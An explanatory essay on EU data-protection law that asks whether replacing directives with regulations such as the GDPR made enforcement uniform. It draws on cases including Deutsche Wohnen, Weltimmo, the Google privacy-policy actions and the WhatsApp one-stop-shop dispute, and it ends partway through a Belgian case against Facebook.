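# Did replacing EU digital directives with regulations make enforcement uniform?

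## What changes when an EU directive becomes a regulation?

The European Union makes most of its general law through directives and regulations. A directive sets a result that each member state writes its own law to achieve. A regulation applies directly as law in every member state. For about twenty years the EU governed personal data and online services mainly through directives, then switched to regulations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the 1995 data protection directive, and the Digital Services Act (for online platforms) and the AI Act followed. Both "acts" are also regulations.

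EU legislators made the switch partly because directives had left each country with a different data protection law, and they wanted the same rules to apply in the same way everywhere. Changing the legal form achieves part of this, because it determines who writes the rules but not who enforces them.

| Law | Form | Adopted | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection directive (95/46/EC) | Directive | 1995 | National laws due by October 1998; ended in May 2018 |
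| E-commerce directive (2000/31/EC) | Directive | 2000 | National laws due by January 2002 |
| GDPR | Regulation | 2016 | From 25 May 2018 |
| Digital Services Act | Regulation | 2022 | In full from 17 February 2024 |
| AI Act | Regulation | 2024 | In stages from 2 February 2025 |

The GDPR fully replaced the earlier data protection directive. The Digital Services Act replaced the e-commerce directive's rules on when an online service is liable for what its users post, but left most of the rest of that directive in force. No directive on AI came before the AI Act. The before-and-after comparison is therefore strongest for the GDPR, which also has the longest record.

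### One rule in both forms

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union defines both directives and regulations (European Union, 2012). A directive binds each state it addresses "as to the result to be achieved" but leaves national authorities "the choice of form and methods". A regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States".

The right of access, for example, lets a person ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. Under Article 12 of the European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995), member states had to guarantee an answer "without excessive delay or expense", but the directive set no number of days and no price. States had three years to turn it into national law, and each had to decide what counted as excessive. A person who wanted their file from a bank relied on their own country's statute, because a directive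 cannot by itself impose a duty on a private company.

Article 12 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires an organisation to respond to a person's request about their data within one month, normally for free. The organisation can extend the deadline by two months if requests are complex or numerous. Shops in Porto and Tallinn have had the same deadline since 25 May 2018. The Portuguese and Estonian parliaments did not have to vote on it and cannot lengthen it.

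A regulation can still leave some choices to member states, and the GDPR leaves quite a few. Under Article 8, children can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, but a state may lower that age to as little as 13. States may also add conditions on the use of genetic and health data, write more specific rules for employees' data, and decide whether authorities can fine public bodies. In *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union restated the general rule that states may not take steps to alter a regulation's scope unless it provides otherwise, and may not pass measures that hide from people the fact that a rule is EU law.

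### The text is European, the enforcement mostly national

The EU has few inspectors of its own. For most EU law, including both directives and regulations, national bodies investigate and punish violations, and they follow national procedure. Under what lawyers call procedural autonomy, each state decides which body handles a case, how it gathers evidence, and which court hears the appeal, unless the EU has set its own procedural rules. But the Court of Justice has ruled that a state may not treat claims under EU law worse than similar domestic claims, and that its procedures may not make EU rights practically impossible to use.

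In data protection, the national bodies are the data protection authorities. These independent regulators investigate organisations, handle complaints and can order changes or impose fines. Every member state must have at least one, and some, such as Germany, have several.

The GDPR leaves national data protection authorities tied to their home legal systems in several ways. An authority may enter a company's premises only as procedural law allows, which in some countries means getting a judge's permission first. The state funds the authority, and the national parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body appoints its members. A company challenges an authority's decision in the courts of that authority's country. Denmark's legal system had no administrative fines of the GDPR kind, so the authority there starts the process and a criminal court imposes the fine. Estonia's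 authority imposes fines through a misdemeanour procedure.

The line between procedure and substance is not always clear, as the Deutsche Wohnen case shows. Deutsche Wohnen, a Berlin property company, held about 163,000 homes through its subsidiaries. In October 2019, Berlin's data protection authority fined it about €14.4 million for keeping tenants' records, including tax and health insurance data, in a system that did not ensure they were erased once they were no longer necessary. The Berlin Regional Court threw the case out. It interpreted the German law on administrative offences as allowing an authority to fine a company only after attributing the offence to an identified person in its management, which the GDPR does not require.

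The prosecutor appealed, and the higher court in Berlin asked the Court of Justice for a ruling, which came in December 2023, more than four years after the fine. The judges held that EU law alone sets the conditions for a GDPR fine. Germany could set the procedure for imposing one but could not add a further condition, least of all one that would weaken the deterrent. This improves on the old system, in which each state designed its own sanctions. But for four years a company in Berlin had a defence that was unavailable in countries without such a rule, even though the same regulation applied in both places.

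Under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can take a member state to the Court of Justice for failing to apply EU law, whether the state never wrote a directive into its statutes or kept a law that contradicts a regulation. If the state ignores the judgment, the Court can order it to pay. This works better against a bad or missing statute than against a slow investigation. The suit is against the state, not the company, and Article 52 of the GDPR forbids data protection authorities to take instructions from anybody. A government that loses can change the law or raise the authority's budget, but it can't tell the authority to finish a particular case. The EU has since made partial exceptions to national enforcement. The Commission itself supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act and the providers of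 general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

### Four things "uniform" can mean

People who argue about whether the GDPR is uniform often mean different things by "uniform". The word has at least four senses here, and a law can be uniform in one but not another.

A regulation almost automatically gives every member state the same text, except where it leaves details for them to fill in. Anyone can check this by reading the law.

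Two regulators can read the same sentence and disagree about what it means. In *The Honest Data Protection Officer's Guide*, a study of access requests in ten European countries, L'Hoiry and Norris noted that under the 1995 directive, German and Hungarian courts had tended to read access rights broadly while British courts read them exceptionally narrowly. Each court was applying its own country's statute, so it is hard to say how much of the gap came from the wording and how much from the judges. A regulation removes the differences in wording because national courts all read the same article. They can refer a disputed phrase to the Court of Justice, whose answer binds all of them, and a country's highest court normally must do so. National courts could also refer questions about directives, but the Court of Justice could interpret only the directive, and national judges then had to fit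 its answer to their own statute. The Deutsche Wohnen reference took two years, and a question that nobody refers can stay open for much longer.

The GDPR harmonised authorities' powers closely but their procedures only loosely. Powers are what an authority may do to a company. Procedure covers who may see the file, when the company gets a hearing, whether the person who complained is a party to the case, and whether the authority can close the matter with a settlement. For example, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), many authorities settle complaints amicably, to the complainant's satisfaction, but in some member states that option isn't available. In 2020 the Commission had already named "major differences in national administrative procedures" as an obstacle in cross-border cases. In July 2023 it proposed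 another regulation on procedure in those cases, which is fairly strong evidence that it didn't think the GDPR had dealt with the problem.

Enforcement has uniform outcomes if similar conduct leads to a similar result, in a similar time, wherever it happens. Outcomes can differ even if everything else matches, because authorities have discretion. Mondaq's *Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* quotes a September 2024 Court of Justice ruling in a case from the German state of Hesse. Under that ruling, an authority that finds a breach need not fine or use any other corrective power where doing so would not be "appropriate, necessary or proportionate" to fixing the problem and making sure the GDPR is fully enforced. So one authority may fine a company while another lawfully takes no action against a similar company because it has already fixed the problem.

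Outcomes are also the hardest of the four to measure. No two cases are alike, and a country that hosts more large companies will tend to issue larger fines even if every EU authority applies the law in the same way. Ranking countries by their fines therefore isn't enough to show whether enforcement is uniform. Enforcement is fully uniform if the same conduct meets the same reading of the law, a comparable procedure and a comparable outcome in every member state. The standard for outcomes is "comparable" because nobody expects 27 countries to issue identical fines.

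### What the GDPR's legislators promised

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU (which represents the national governments) explained their aims in the GDPR's recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs that come before a law's articles. In recital 9 they wrote that the 1995 directive "has not prevented fragmentation in the implementation of data protection across the Union". Their goal in recital 10 was "consistent and homogenous application of the rules", and recital 13 adds consistent monitoring and equivalent sanctions in all member states. In terms of the four meanings, they promised uniform application and penalties as well as a common text.

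The 1995 directive had the same ambition. Its legislators wrote in recital 8 that the level of protection must be equivalent in all member states. In recital 9 they conceded that the room they were leaving to states meant "disparities could arise in the implementation of the Directive", and disparities did arise. Twenty-one years later, the GDPR's recitals described the harm from national differences, including distorted competition and regulators who could not do their jobs properly, in much the same terms as the directive had, but the remedy was now a regulation.

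On paper the GDPR equalised a good deal:

- **Text.** One set of duties and rights replaced the national statutes, apart from the openings already mentioned.
- **Powers.** The directive gave examples of the powers an authority might have, and the power to fine was not among them. Article 58 of the GDPR is a closed list of six investigative and ten corrective powers, from a warning up to a ban on using the data, and every authority must have all of them. States may add to the list but can't subtract from it.
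- **Maximum fines.** The directive told states to lay down their own sanctions. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, the most serious breaches carry a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a group with a turnover of €50 billion the ceiling is €2 billion, in Malta as much as in France. Lesser breaches carry half that: €10 million or 2%.

The legislators also added machinery for cases that touch several countries, the one-stop-shop, in which one national authority leads and the others take part.

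The discretion that remains in the regulations is mostly in how authorities enforce them. The GDPR sets maximum fines but no minimum, and an authority picks the amount by weighing eleven factors, the last of which is any other circumstance that makes the breach better or worse. The rules on how quickly authorities must act are even looser. A company that receives an access request has one month to respond. If it doesn't, and the person complains, the authority must investigate and report the outcome "within a reasonable period". The complainant can go to court after three months without any news, but the GDPR sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. This standard for authorities is about as vague as the one the 1995 directive set for companies, and each country's authorities and courts have to work out what is reasonable.

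## How unevenly was the 1995 data protection directive enforced?

Three official studies, all written while the directive was in force, document how differently member states enforced it. The European Commission's *First report on the implementation of the Data Protection Directive (95/46/EC)* (2003) covers the 15 countries then in the EU. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Data Protection in the European Union* (2010) draws on reports that national legal experts wrote about all 27 member states in early 2009. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012), which accompanied the proposal for the GDPR, is the most detailed of the three, but the Commission was arguing for a new law, and its cost figures in particular need checking.

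### Late laws and different definitions

National laws were due in October 1998, but only a few states had theirs ready. In December 1999 the Commission decided to sue France, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Germany and the Netherlands notified their laws in 2001. The Court of Justice ruled against Luxembourg, whose law took effect in 2002. Ireland had only just passed a complete law when the Commission reported in May 2003. France avoided a judgment by notifying a statute from 1978, and passed its new law in August 2004, nearly six years late.

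The Commission's report was 18 months late, which the Commission blamed on the slow member states. Bygrave, in *EC data protection Directive survives first official review*, thought the size of the task and a shortage of resources in the Commission's data protection unit also contributed.

The countries that adopted the directive late already had data protection laws. By 1995 only Italy and Greece had none, and both were among the first to adopt the new rules. Countries with older laws were often slower because they could rely on those laws in the meantime. The directive also achieved one of its main aims. In 2003 the Commission knew of no case since the directive's adoption in which a member state had blocked a transfer of personal data to another on data protection grounds. But it judged that the differences between national laws were still "too great". Some of these differences broke the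 directive, and others fell within the discretion it allowed. The Commission chose to press for better implementation and closer cooperation between authorities before considering an amendment.

Companies often rely on consent to justify using someone's data, but the requirements for it differed between countries. Under the directive, consent had to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. German law generally required it in writing, and Italian law required written documentation. France, Ireland, Romania and the United Kingdom did not define consent in their data protection laws, and British practice accepted that people could sometimes consent by implication. A company could therefore obtain consent that was valid in the United Kingdom but not in Germany.

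States also disagreed about which data were sensitive enough to need extra protection. The Czech Republic, Estonia and Slovenia added biometric data to the directive's list, and Poland added party membership. Some national laws left out ethnic origin or political opinions, although both were on the directive's list. Some states required patients' informed consent before doctors could report cancer cases to a registry, and others did not. As a result, according to the European Commission, registries could not operate in some countries and cancer rates could not be compared reliably across the EU.

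The directive set up the Article 29 Working Party, where national data protection authorities met to agree on common interpretations. The group had adopted 187 opinions by July 2011, but none was binding, and authorities often couldn't apply interpretations they had endorsed because their national laws did not allow it.

### Powers, fines and money

Article 28 of the directive required every state to give its authority powers to investigate, intervene and take part in legal proceedings. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights found that several states had not fully done so. Authorities in Austria, Hungary and Poland could warn a company to end unlawful conduct but could not enforce the warning. Belgium's authority could not order a company to erase data or stop using it. The British authority could audit a company only at the company's request. In most countries inspectors could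 search business premises without a warrant, but British and French inspectors needed one.

Some authorities could not impose fines. The Commission's 2012 assessment gives two differing lists of examples. Both include Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Hungary and Lithuania, but only the main text includes Poland and Sweden, and only an annex includes the United Kingdom. The UK entry was out of date, because the country's authority had gained the power to fine in April 2010. These discrepancies suggest that a reliable overview was hard to get.

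Maximum fines also varied widely. The figures below for Lithuania, Italy, Germany and Spain come from the Commission, and those for France and Britain from each country's statutes.

| Country | Maximum fine around 2012 |
|---|---|
| Lithuania | €290 |
| Italy | €120,000 |
| France | €150,000 for a first breach, €300,000 for a repeat |
| Germany | €300,000 |
| Spain | €601,000 |
| United Kingdom | £500,000 (roughly €600,000) |

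Spain's maximum fine was about 2,000 times Lithuania's. These maximums are only a rough guide to what a company could pay, because a case might involve several breaches or several authorities. In 2008 the supermarket chain Lidl accepted fines totalling €1.4 million in Germany. In April 2014 Italy's authority announced a €1 million fine against Google over Street View, its street photography service. That was eight times the Commission's maximum for Italy, so the Commission's figure can't have been the limit for every kind of breach.

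Authorities rarely imposed penalties near the maximum. The Agency found a general preference for "soft" methods such as advice and registration, and in some states courts or authorities had hardly ever punished anyone. It placed Finland, Ireland, Sweden and the United Kingdom among the countries that stressed prevention, and the Czech Republic, Greece and Latvia among those that prioritised enforcement after a breach. The Commission reported in 2012 that authorities in all member states used formal sanctions as a last resort. Enforcement was therefore fairly even in one respect, because companies that broke the law were unlikely to face heavy penalties in almost any member state.

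Enforcement was uneven partly because some authorities lacked money and staff. In 2003 the Commission already suspected that authorities had too few resources and gave enforcement a low priority. In 2010 the Agency named 11 countries whose authorities could not carry out all their tasks for lack of resources: Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, France, Greece, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania and Slovakia. These countries varied widely in wealth and size.

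The studies mostly describe the authorities' shortage of money and staff without figures. The few numbers they give concern the fees that companies in some countries paid to register their use of personal data. A single registration cost between about €23 and €599. Most authorities that collected fees could keep them. The fees made up between 1.2% and 100% of an authority's budget, and the United Kingdom's authority was funded entirely this way. The European Commission expected each authority to need at least two or three staff for EU cooperation under the regulation that replaced the directive, and worried that small countries would struggle to find them. Some authorities were already too short of money to attend the Working Party's meetings regularly. *Data Protection Authorities* (2010), a worldwide survey, found that only five authorities devoted more than a tenth of their investigation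 and enforcement work to international cases.

### Which country's law applied?

A company active in several EU countries had to work out which national laws applied to it. Under Article 4 of the directive, a state applied its own law when a company processed data in the context of the activities of an "establishment" on its territory. A company with a single office in Vienna that sold online to the rest of the EU followed Austrian law. If it opened branches in nine other EU countries, each branch's activities came under local law, so the company had to follow ten laws. Authorities read "establishment" broadly, and even a single agent could be enough. A company from outside the EU with no establishment there had to follow a member state's law if it used equipment in that state, which most authorities thought included placing cookies on a user's computer.

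The Commission illustrated the result with a hypothetical chain that had its head office in one country and shops in 14 others. Five of the 15 states did not require the chain to register. The other ten charged between €25 and €500 each, and in each of them the chain paid a local lawyer for four hours' work at €250 an hour. Registration cost €12,475 in all, including €10,000 for the lawyers.

Authorities faced the same uncertainty, and the Court of Justice did not settle how far their power to impose penalties reached until October 2015, 17 years after the directive's deadline. Inside Privacy's *CJEU rules on applicable law and powers of national data protection authorities* describes the case of Weltimmo, a company registered in Slovakia that ran websites advertising property in Hungary. Advertisements were free for the first month. Many advertisers then asked Weltimmo to delete their advertisements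 and data, but the company kept both, sent bills, and passed non-payers' details to debt collectors. Hungary's authority fined it 10 million forints (about €32,000), the maximum under Hungarian law at the time. Weltimmo argued that the Hungarian authority could not fine a Slovak company and should have asked its Slovak counterpart to act.

In *Weltimmo v NAIH* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a state could apply its data protection law to a company registered in another state if the company carried on a real and effective activity, even a minimal one, through stable arrangements in the first state. Woods (2015), a law professor, notes that the judges read "establishment" broadly to protect fundamental rights. Weltimmo had a representative in Hungary who dealt with unpaid debts, a Hungarian bank account and letter box, and websites in Hungarian. These facts pointed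 towards Hungarian law, but the Court left the final decision to the Hungarian judges.

On the second question, the Court held that if Slovak law applied after all, the authority could still receive and investigate the complaints but could not impose a penalty. It would have to ask the Slovak authority to establish whether there had been a breach and to penalise any breach it found. The directive required authorities to cooperate but, as the European Commission had pointed out in 2012, they had no legal obligation to reply to such a request or to report the outcome, so cooperation depended on "good will".

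### One privacy policy, six national actions

Google's 2012 privacy policy allows something close to a controlled comparison, because six authorities examined the same conduct under national versions of the directive. In January 2012 Google announced that it would replace more than 60 privacy policies with one. The new policy took effect on 1 March and allowed the company to combine data about a person from services such as Gmail, YouTube and its search engine.

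The Article 29 Working Party asked the French authority to examine Google's privacy policy on behalf of the other national authorities. In October 2012 the authorities wrote jointly to Google. They concluded that Google did not tell people clearly enough what it did with their data, gave them too little control over how it combined the data, and would not say how long it kept the data. They gave Google about four months to respond. Google did not make the changes they wanted, and in April 2013 the authorities of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom each took up the matter under their own national law. In Germany the Hamburg authority was responsible because Google had its German office there.

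| Country | Date | Main finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | December 2013 | Google combined data without a valid legal basis, kept them too long and made it hard for people to use their rights | €900,000 fine |
| France | January 2014 | Google informed users badly, set no limits on how long it kept data and combined them without a legal basis | €150,000 fine and a notice on google.fr for 48 hours |
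| Italy | July 2014 | Google gave too little information and did not get consent for profiling users | 18 months to comply, no fine |
| Germany (Hamburg) | September 2014 | Google built user profiles without a sufficient legal basis | Order to change its practice, no fine |
| Netherlands | December 2014 | Google combined data without properly informing users or asking for consent | Order to comply or pay up to €15 million |
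| United Kingdom | January 2015 | The policy was too vague about how Google used data | Signed promise to improve it, no fine |

After a joint investigation, the authorities read the law in much the same way, but the outcomes were very different, largely because of national statutes. The French authority imposed the maximum fine for a first breach. Spain's authority found three breaches and imposed a €300,000 fine for each, the maximum for breaches of that grade. The Dutch authority had no general power to fine until 2016, but it could order a company to comply and set a penalty for disobedience, which let it threaten the largest penalty. British law allowed a fine only where a breach was likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and the British authority did not think this one had caused either.

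The last of the six results came nearly three years after the policy started. The two fines totaled €1.05 million, for a company with revenue of about $60 billion in 2013. At that revenue, the GDPR's 4% ceiling would have been about $2.4 billion.

The case is weaker evidence about the countries that took no part. Most authorities brought no formal action of their own. They may have disagreed with the six, lacked the staff, or been content to let larger authorities do the work, and the outcome doesn't show which.

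In 2012 the European Commission described another case, in which authorities did disagree about the law. It did not name the company, but its description of an online map with pictures of buildings and passers-by fits Street View. Some authorities punished the company, while others concluded that the service complied with data protection law. After a public outcry in one country, the company negotiated extra safeguards with the authority there but refused to offer them to people in other countries who had similar complaints. The Working Party tried but failed to agree on a common position.

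### Testing the €2.9 billion estimate

In its 2012 assessment the Commission estimated that differences between national laws cost businesses about €2.9 billion a year in administrative work. It reached the figure in four steps:

1. **Companies that handle personal data.** The EU had about 21 million businesses. The Commission assumed that 42% were in practice subject to the directive, which gave 8.8 million.
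2. **Companies active across borders.** In a survey, 21% of retailers sold to consumers in other EU countries. The Commission applied that share to all 8.8 million companies and assumed that half of the resulting group also had an establishment abroad. This left about 926,000.
3. **Number of countries.** The same survey divided the cross-border sellers into those selling to one other country, to two or three, and to four or more. The Commission's total matches a calculation that counts one, two and four extra countries for these groups.
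4. **Cost per country.** Adapting to each extra country's law took ten hours of legal work (€2,500), translation (€2,000) and ten hours of clerical work (€500). A company paid this €5,000 once every five years, or €1,000 a year.

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are poor. The 42% figure comes from a panel of 383 small and medium-sized businesses that had volunteered to answer questions. It is roughly the average of the share that had a privacy page on their website and the share that had ever told people how they used their data. The Commission gave no evidence that half of cross-border sellers had an establishment abroad. If the true share was a tenth, the estimate would fall to about €580 million.

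The third step distorts the estimate most. A company can sell to four countries with a website and a courier, but it needs at least an agent in each to be established there. The Commission still assumed that half of sellers had establishments in the countries they sold to, whether they sold to one country or ten. This gave 573,000 companies established in at least four other member states, which account for 79% of the total. The EU had only about 43,000 companies with 250 or more employees in 2008. If all of those had branches in four other countries and no smaller company did, the total would be about €790 million.

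Answers from the Commission's own business panel also cast doubt on the cost of €2,500 for each extra country. Only 78 of the 383 businesses had ever paid for legal advice on data protection, and of the 63 that gave a price, 45 had paid €700 or less. Only 19 businesses reported difficulties in sending personal data to another member state, though more than half said they did not know or that the question did not apply. The panel was mostly asked about simple needs such as a website's privacy page, so a company with foreign branches may well have paid more.

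The Commission's €2.9 billion estimate would be higher if it had included the cost of meeting different security requirements, costs to companies based outside the EU, and sales that businesses never made because the rules put them off. It also counted only four extra countries for a company that might have operated in 20. Fragmentation clearly cost large international companies money, but an estimate of hundreds of millions of euros in paperwork is easier to defend than €2.9 billion.

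Even a perfect estimate would be weak evidence of uneven enforcement, because the Commission was estimating the cost of differences in the text of national laws. Companies pay lawyers to read those laws whether or not anybody enforces them. The Commission also assumed that a regulation would remove the whole €2.9 billion. After subtracting the cost of new duties, it estimated a net saving of about €1.6 billion a year.

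### What nobody counted

The directive created no common register of cases. It required each authority to publish regular reports but did not specify what to count or how to define a complaint, an investigation or a sanction. To estimate how many registrations companies had filed in 2009, the Commission added up the figures in the authorities' annual reports and got 552,840. Five countries, including Germany and Spain, had provided no figure, so the Commission rounded the total up to 650,000.

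There was even less information about results. For 25 of the 27 member states, the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights could not establish in 2010 the range of compensation that courts had awarded in data protection cases. The Commission noted in 2012 that, in countries where authorities took part in court cases at all, the number of such cases ranged from two to 143 a year. It did not explain how much of that gap was due to different levels of activity and how much to different court systems.

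Compliance was even harder to measure. In 2003 the European Commission admitted that it lacked accurate information on whether companies obeyed the law and was relying partly on anecdotes. Its online questionnaire drew responses from 9,156 individuals and 982 organisations, but the Commission warned that these self-selected respondents were not a representative sample.

Differences in powers and maximum fines before 2018 are reasonably well documented, and the Google case shows how they could produce different outcomes from the same conduct. But there is no reliable EU-wide total of complaints, investigations or fines under the directive to compare with the statistics that authorities have published since, which limits what can be learned about the GDPR's effect. A rise in recorded fines after May 2018 partly reflects higher maximum fines and better records, and doesn't by itself show that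 authorities had become more alike.

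## How does the GDPR's one-stop-shop work, and where do cases get stuck?

Under the directive, six authorities pursued Google's 2012 privacy policy in six separate proceedings. The GDPR's legislators created the one-stop-shop so that cases like that would have a single proceeding and a single result. One national authority leads the case and the others comment on its draft decision. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, or the Board) settles the dispute by vote. The Board consists of the heads of the national data protection authorities and the EU institutions' data protection supervisor. The European Commission attends without a vote.

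The GDPR sets short deadlines for the end of this procedure and almost none for the beginning, where most of the time goes.

### From complaint to final decision

Suppose a woman in Vienna complains to the Austrian authority that a social network with its European head office in Dublin ignored her request for a copy of her data. Under Article 56, the lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. This is normally its central administration in the EU, but if another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, that office counts instead. Here the Irish authority leads, and the Austrian authority is a concerned authority because the case affects someone on its territory.

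A company's lead authority can depend on where it makes decisions about personal data, rather than where it has its European headquarters. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million over how it obtained consent for personalised advertising on Android phones. Google argued that the Irish authority should lead the case because its European headquarters was in Dublin. The French authority found that the Dublin office did not then decide how Android used data, so Google had no main establishment for this purpose and any national authority could act. The day after the fine, Google's Irish company took over responsibility for European users' data. A company with no office in the EU also has no lead authority and must deal with each national authority separately.

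The lead authority then investigates. It must exchange all relevant information with the concerned authorities and try to reach consensus. The only firm deadline at this stage is in Article 61, which gives an authority one month to answer a formal request for help. Authorities mostly send informal requests instead, which carry no deadline and no strict duty to reply. According to the European Commission, they had sent each other almost 1,000 formal requests and about 12,300 informal ones by November 2023. Many of the informal requests were probably small favours that didn't need a formal request. Authorities had also started only five joint operations, in which staff from several countries investigate together, and they blamed differences in national procedure for the low number.

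The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities involved. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", which must dispute either the finding on whether the company broke the law or the planned penalty, and explain what risk the draft poses to people's rights. An authority that doesn't object in that time counts as agreeing, and the decision binds it.

If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the other authorities get two more weeks to object. If it rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the Board (EDPB 2020). The Board has one month to adopt a binding decision by a two-thirds majority, and can take a second month for complex cases. If it misses that deadline, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority (EDPB 2021).

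The lead authority then issues the final decision to the company, which can appeal in the lead authority's country. If the authorities reject the complaint, the Austrian authority issues the rejection instead, so the woman in Vienna can appeal in an Austrian court.

| Step | GDPR article | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint reaches the lead authority | 56 | None |
| Lead authority investigates | 60 | None |
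| Lead authority circulates a draft decision | 60 | "Without delay" |
| Concerned authorities object | 60 | Four weeks |
| Lead authority revises the draft or refers the dispute | 60, 65 | None |
| Concerned authorities object to a revised draft | 60 | Two weeks |
| Board adopts a binding decision | 65 | One month, or up to two and a half |
| Lead authority issues the final decision | 60, 65 | One month after the Board's decision; none if there was no dispute |
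| Courts hear an appeal | 78 | None |

### The WhatsApp case

On 10 December 2018, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook (now Meta). It had received complaints from users and non-users, but it chose to run a general investigation on its own initiative into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Non-users were affected because the app could upload a user's address book, including the phone numbers of people who had never signed up.

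On 24 December 2020 the Irish authority sent its draft decision to the other authorities. It had found that WhatsApp gave people too little information, and it proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million. The German federal authority and the authorities of Baden-Württemberg, France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal objected. The Irish authority failed to reach a compromise with them and referred the dispute to the Board on 3 June 2021. On 28 July the Board ruled against the draft on most of the main points.

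| Point in dispute | Irish draft | Board's binding decision |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users' numbers after WhatsApp had turned them into shortened codes | No longer personal data | Still personal data |
| WhatsApp's explanation of the "legitimate interests" it relied on | Good enough | Breach |
| General principle of transparency | No finding | Breach |
| Group turnover | Relevant only to the maximum fine | Also relevant to the amount |
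| Several breaches at once | Amount reflects the gravest | Amount reflects all of them |
| Time to comply | Six months | Three months |
| Fine | €30 million to €50 million | Must be higher |

The Board did not name a figure. The Irish authority set the fine at €225 million in a decision dated 20 August 2021 and announced on 2 September. Of this, €90 million was for breaching the transparency principle, a breach its draft had not included. The final fine was 4.5 to 7.5 times the proposed one, but only about 0.3% of Facebook's 2020 revenue of $86 billion.

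On substance, the mechanism worked as its designers intended, because the objections changed both the interpretation of the law and the penalty. Without them, the Irish regulator's interpretation of what counts as personal data would have applied to WhatsApp throughout the EU.

It was much less successful on speed. The case took 984 days from opening to final decision. The three stages with a firm deadline (objections, the Board's ruling and the final decision) took 106 of them. The Irish authority spent 745 days on the investigation and draft, and another 133 between the end of the objection period and the referral. The GDPR sets no time limit for these stages, which took almost 90% of the total.

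The court proceedings have lasted longer than the investigation. WhatsApp asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the Board's decision. In December 2022 that court refused to hear the case because it saw the Board's decision as an intermediate step. It said WhatsApp could challenge only the final Irish decision, in an Irish court. WhatsApp appealed, and on 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed with the General Court in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026). It held that the Board's decision is open to challenge because it comes from an EU body, sets out that body's final position and binds the national authorities. The decision was also of direct concern to WhatsApp, because the Irish authority had no discretion to change the result.

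The Court of Justice sent the question of whether WhatsApp had broken the law back to the General Court, more than seven years after the inquiry began. WhatsApp welcomed the ruling and, as The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026) reported, called the Board an "unelected authority" whose decisions affect businesses across the EU.

The judgment helps uniformity in one respect, because EU judges can now review the Board's reading of the GDPR without waiting for a national court to refer a question. But a company may now have to challenge the Board's ruling in Luxembourg and the rest of the lead authority's decision in a national court, and each case can delay the other. At the end of 2025, six other challenges to the Board's dispute decisions were pending in the General Court, most of them brought by Meta and its subsidiaries. Appeals also delay payment,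 because the Irish authority needs a court to confirm a fine before it can collect. By February 2026 it had collected €17.5 million of the more than €4 billion in fines it had imposed, according to Business Recorder's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026).

### Can the Board order a wider investigation?

In the WhatsApp case, the Board ruled on facts the Irish authority had already gathered. The problem is harder when a concerned authority thinks the lead authority has investigated too little. If the lead authority never looks at a practice, its draft decision will contain no finding on that practice for the others to dispute.

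The Austrian privacy group noyb filed three complaints, against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. It argued that the services forced people to consent by making them accept new terms. In its draft decisions, the Irish authority accepted that a service could in principle rely on its contract with users to process their data. Other authorities objected, and in December 2022 the European Data Protection Board rejected the contract argument in all three cases. It also told the Irish authority to investigate further, including whether the companies used sensitive data, such as health or political views, for advertising.

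The Irish authority issued the fines but refused to open the new investigations. It argued that the Board had no general power to supervise national authorities and could not order one to conduct an open-ended investigation. It then sued the Board in three cases (T-70/23, T-84/23 and T-111/23), one for each service.

The General Court dismissed all three cases on 29 January 2025. It held that the Board may decide every matter raised in a relevant and reasoned objection, including matters the lead authority failed to examine. Otherwise, the lead could keep a question from the other authorities by leaving it out of its investigation. The court also rejected the argument about independence, because the GDPR requires authorities to cooperate and the Board is made up of independent authorities. The lead authority still carries out the investigation and writes the new draft. The EDPB's 2025 annual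 report, *Clarity in action*, lists all three cases as closed.

The ruling strengthens the Board, but only late in a case. The complaints were filed in 2018, the Board issued its order in 2022, and the judgment came in 2025. Concerned authorities had no formal way to force a ruling on the scope of an investigation until the lead authority had finished it.

A fourth complaint that noyb filed on the same day, with a similar argument about forced consent, led to the French fine against Google. The fine came just under eight months later, while the Irish decisions on Facebook and Instagram took about four and a half years. The companies and facts differed, so the one-stop-shop can't explain the whole gap. But the French authority didn't have to circulate a draft decision, persuade other authorities to accept it or refer a dispute.

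### When another authority may act alone

The GDPR gives concerned authorities three ways to act when the lead authority is slow. Under Article 56, they may handle a case that concerns only an office in their own country or substantially affects people only there, unless the lead decides within three weeks to take it. Under Article 61, an authority may take a provisional measure on its own territory if a formal request for help goes unanswered for a month. Under Article 66, it may also take such a measure in exceptional cases when it sees an urgent need to protect people. Urgent measures last at most three months. To make them permanent, the authority must ask the Board for an urgent decision, which the Board adopts within two weeks by simple majority.

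In September 2015, the predecessor of Belgium's data protection authority sued Facebook in Brussels for using cookies and buttons embedded in other websites to track the browsing of people in Belgium, including people without a Facebook account. It won in February 2018. Facebook appealed, arguing that once the GDPR applied, only the Irish authority could bring such a case.

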